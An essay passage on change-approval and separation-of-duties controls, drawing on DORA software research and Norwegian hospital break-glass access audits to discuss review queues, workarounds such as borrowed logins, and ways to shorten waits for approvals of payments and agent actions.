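DORA agrees that no one person should control a change from start to finish, and proposes meeting that requirement through peer review, in which a colleague on the same team approves the change. The hospital would review its payment rules in much the same way, testing every edit and having a second person approve it. DORA also suggests fixed limits, such as blocking any change that would raise computing costs above a threshold, even if a colleague has approved it. To separate the duties fully, the system must also refuse any edit without a logged approval and let only the installation software put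 accepted rules into the payment system.

Much of the review's effectiveness depends on that last restriction. The analyst who wrote an edit can bypass review if they can also change the rules directly in the payment system or switch off the approval requirement. An auditor should therefore test those two permissions as well as read a sample of approvals.

Peer review is faster because the reviewer already knows the system and doesn't have to wait for a meeting. According to DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. But close colleagues are more likely to share a misunderstanding, as Citibank's three approvers did, or to do each other favours. For a change to the payment limits, the hospital might reasonably require a reviewer from outside the analyst's team and accept the longer wait.

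#### More changes for the same reviewers

In *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey summarise DORA's 2025 survey, in which greater use of AI went with both more releases and more instability. They also describe comments from 1,110 Google engineers, many of whom said that time saved in writing code went into checking it. With AI, an engineer can produce a huge change in minutes, but a colleague still has to read every line. The comments came from one company, and earlier questions may have prompted people to talk about code generation.

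Google Cloud (2025) reports that without good automated tests, version control and fast feedback, a larger volume of changes leads to more failures. DORA's *ROI of AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) counts the resulting instability as a cost to set against the gains because, in InfoQ's (2026) summary, more code moving faster can overwhelm manual review gates.

Under the queue formula, doubling a reviewer's requests from six an hour to 12 makes the queue grow indefinitely, rather than just doubling the mean wait from 10 minutes to 20. At Spotify, the number of changes merged each month more than doubled as developers used AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The company responded by changing its testing, monitoring and capacity to reverse releases. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks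 in software delivery*, reports pressure on reviewers in a study by JetBrains, which makes programming tools.

All this research is about software, where a team can usually reverse a bad release. It supports replacing distant committees with informed colleagues and automated tests, but it provides very little evidence on whether the hospital should drop the witness for an irreversible $240,000 payment.

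### Emergency access in Norwegian hospitals

HIPAA requires American hospitals to have an emergency access procedure because a doctor treating an unconscious patient can't wait for approval to open the chart. The problem also arises outside emergencies. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, describes care as too unpredictable to fit strict access rules, so clinicians sometimes need a way around them. Break-glass access lets clinicians bypass the rules, usually after giving a reason.

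Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital records system that relied heavily on this exception mechanism. Staff used it so often and so widely that the researchers no longer considered it an exception. Nobody could realistically search the log for misuse, because it was enormous and many of the reasons were uninformative or came from a preset list.

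*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* gives figures for a Norwegian study, probably the same one. About 45% of users had authorised their own access to patient records, and about half of 100,000 records had been opened this way.

Norway's auditor general, Riksrevisjonen, looked at the problem again in its 2014 report on four large hospital trusts, *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*. Auditors watched staff use the records system in 16 departments. The trusts had two kinds of exception. The milder one opened the record of a patient who had not yet arrived, had gone home, or was in another department. The emergency one could open any patient's record, but two of the trusts didn't use it.

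Both kinds required a reason, but every trust's system accepted any word or even a single character. Staff complained that the preset reasons didn't match their work. The auditors concluded that nobody could properly check afterwards whether the access had been necessary.

Few people were checking anyway:

| Hospital trust | Checks of the access logs |
|---|---|
| Oslo University Hospital | Twice-yearly reviews of well-known patients' logs, and checks after patients' complaints |
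| Bergen | Monthly review of emergency access; other checks sporadic |
| St. Olav's, Trondheim | About ten a year, by its own estimate |
| University Hospital of North Norway | 45 in three years |

Oslo alone recorded more than 100 million look-ups a year. At one minute each, reviewing them all would take about 1.7 million hours, which is a year's work for more than 900 full-time employees. Reviewing one in a thousand would still occupy nearly one full-time employee. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian simulation, concluded that a large hospital couldn't audit even the exceptions in full, and that auditing even a few percent of them would be a very big job.

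All four trusts told the auditors that their checks were unsuited to finding staff who snooped. St. Olav's had caught snoopers only after specific suspicions or tips from patients. The trusts were planning software to look for unusual patterns across the whole log, which is probably the only way to review one this size. The audit is 12 years old, so it is a poor guide to Norwegian hospitals today, but it is still useful evidence of how a review can lapse while it remains in every written procedure.

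#### How an exception becomes the ordinary route

The process usually starts with a gap in the normal rules. Suppose a hospital gives nurses access to a patient's record only from admission, but nurses prepare for operations two days earlier, so they use the exception for every patient on the list. It works immediately, nobody objects, and new colleagues learn it as the way to open a record.

The exception also removes the pressure to fix the rule, which someone would have rewritten within a week if the nurses had been locked out. Legitimate entries fill the log and make the few improper ones hard to find. A reviewer with five exceptions a week can phone everyone involved, but a reviewer with 5,000 will check almost none, and staff will notice. *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, guidance for the Norwegian health sector, tells organisations to follow up each self-granted emergency access as a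 departure from procedure. This is sensible when staff rarely use emergency access, but impossible when they use it to open half the records.

Rostad and Edsberg still found the log useful, because when staff gave informative reasons, these showed which needs the ordinary rules had missed. The hospital could count its exceptions by reason each month and turn the common legitimate ones into normal permissions, such as access for nurses two days before an operation. The remaining exceptions would then be few enough to read.

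The same applies to payments. The finance director might have an emergency route for paying a courier who won't release blood supplies until paid. If the director uses it twice a year, the hospital should look closely at each use. But if the director uses it every Friday because the controller leaves at three o'clock, the hospital needs someone to cover Friday afternoons.

### Broad grants, bulk approval and borrowed accounts

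When there is no emergency route, or that route is also slow, people find other ways to keep working. Managers may grant far more access than a job requires to avoid handling more requests later. Reviewers may clear a long queue by approving everything in it. Colleagues may share an account so that work continues when one of them is out.

Riksrevisjonen found that several trusts granted broad access. At St. Olav's, some pharmacists and physiotherapists who treated physical illness had routine access to psychiatric records. Staff at several trusts had permissions they didn't know about, and none of the trusts systematically removed access when people changed jobs internally. In Northern Norway, one employee's use of the milder exception opened the record to other staff for 24 hours, whether or not they were treating the patient.

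Staff had borrowed colleagues' logins in three of the four Oslo departments and in one department in Bergen. The audit doesn't show how much of this was due to slow access. Some of it was probably due to convenience or careless practice.

Borrowed logins and overly broad grants are worse for the hospital than a visible exception, because nothing in the log looks unusual. When someone borrows a login, the log records the wrong person, and a broad grant makes unnecessary access look normal. Punishing staff without shortening the wait will probably make them better at hiding these workarounds. Managers could instead treat a shared login or a burst of approvals seconds apart as a sign that the queue is too long, and find out what people were waiting for. Someone who lends out an approver's account may still deserve discipline.

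### Shortening the wait without removing the witness

The formula suggests looking first at how many requests reach the reviewer. Cutting arrivals from 11 an hour to 10 removes 9% of the work but halves the mean time to a decision. People in Yan's experiment achieved a cut of about 40% by writing rules. A 40% cut would reduce arrivals from 10 an hour to six and the mean time to a decision from 30 minutes to 10.

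Organizations can reduce approval requests by approving some types of change in advance. The hospital could decide that adding a telephone extension to a supplier's record never needs a second person's approval, provided the main number stays the same. DORA's guidance lists treating all changes alike as a common mistake, because it leaves reviewers too little time for the risky ones. But with advance approval, the hospital no longer has a witness for each change and relies on the judgment of whoever defined the type. A thief could add an extension that the controller later dials to confirm a new bank account. Each type therefore needs an owner who reviews it regularly, and a person should still check a sample of the changes.

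Batching keeps a human witness while reducing the work per request. Twelve routine invoices might take an hour to check separately but only 20 minutes together, since the controller opens the supplier files once and can compare the invoices side by side. However, the early ones wait longer. If the controller reviews the batch at 3 p.m., an invoice that arrived at 9 a.m. waits six hours, which hardly matters when payment is due in 30 days. One bad invoice is also easier to miss among eleven good ones. The controller should be able to reject a single invoice without delaying the rest.

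Batching works much less well for software. Baolin and Harvey recommend small batches for AI-generated code, so that a colleague can review and test each change. Unlike similar invoices, which remain separate decisions in a batch, code changes can interact, and a failure is harder to trace when many changes go live together.

#### More approvers, and approvers on call

A request made at two in the morning may wait seven hours for someone to arrive at work, even if the queue is short. An on-call rota can cut the wait to minutes. If the first approver doesn't respond within ten minutes, the system can contact a deputy.

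Keeping managers on call overnight to approve requests adds to the hospital's wage bill and interrupts their sleep, and each additional approver means another account to protect. Their decisions may also be worse, because a manager who has just woken up may not know the supplier or be able to reach anyone there. The hospital could let on-call staff approve only what can't wait until morning, such as an urgent repair to the records system, and leave new bank details for the day team.

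During the day, two people who share one queue can reduce an hour's wait to about six minutes, as the table shows, because a request waits only when both are busy. At 11 requests an hour, each is then idle for more than half the day. A finance director who sees this idle time as waste will be tempted to assign them more requests, which would bring the wait back. The hospital can instead give them other work that is easy to interrupt. The calculation also assumes that either person can decide alone. Under dual authorization, both must review each request, which adds to the total work and leaves the first person with as many requests as before.

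#### Doing the reversible part first

Often only the last step of a task needs to wait for approval. While the controller is busy, the agent can match the $240,000 invoice to its order, prepare the payment and schedule it for the due date. The new account number can stay in a separate field that no payment can use until the controller approves the number. The supplier may not notice if that approval takes a day.

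Software teams do something similar when they release a change to 1% of users, watch for errors, then continue or reverse it. A colleague can review the early results before the change reaches everyone. Those first users still bear the risk, and reversing the change doesn't undo everything it did, such as sending customers the wrong bill.

Staging takes more engineering than a simple gate, and it depends on other systems treating the staged change as provisional. Suppose an agent proposes removing a penicillin allergy from a patient's chart. The chart can keep the allergy active and show the proposed removal beside it as unconfirmed. But if the pharmacy's software reads only the latest entry, it will treat the allergy as gone. The hospital has to test every system that reads the record before it can call the change reversible.

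#### When nobody answers

Some requests will reach their time limit even when the queue is well staffed. The safe outcome then depends on whether wrongly blocking the request or wrongly allowing it would do more harm. A payment to a new account should stay blocked, because a late payment costs less than a stolen one. A request to open an emergency patient's chart should succeed and be logged. A hospital might install an automatic security update on a few machines and hold it back from the rest.

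Blocking an action when its approval request times out makes the system less reliable. A genuine supplier may go unpaid, and anyone who can flood the controller with requests can stop legitimate payments without stealing a password. Limiting how many requests each agent or clerk can submit reduces this risk. An agent that automatically resubmits expired requests can also fill the queue with repeats, so each expired request should keep its original place in the queue and go to a deputy.

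The person who started the task also needs to know what happened. If the hospital's clerk sees only "payment failed", the obvious next step is to try again or find another way to pay. A message saying that the payment is on hold with the deputy controller and will get an answer by four o'clock gives the clerk less reason to bypass the approval gate.
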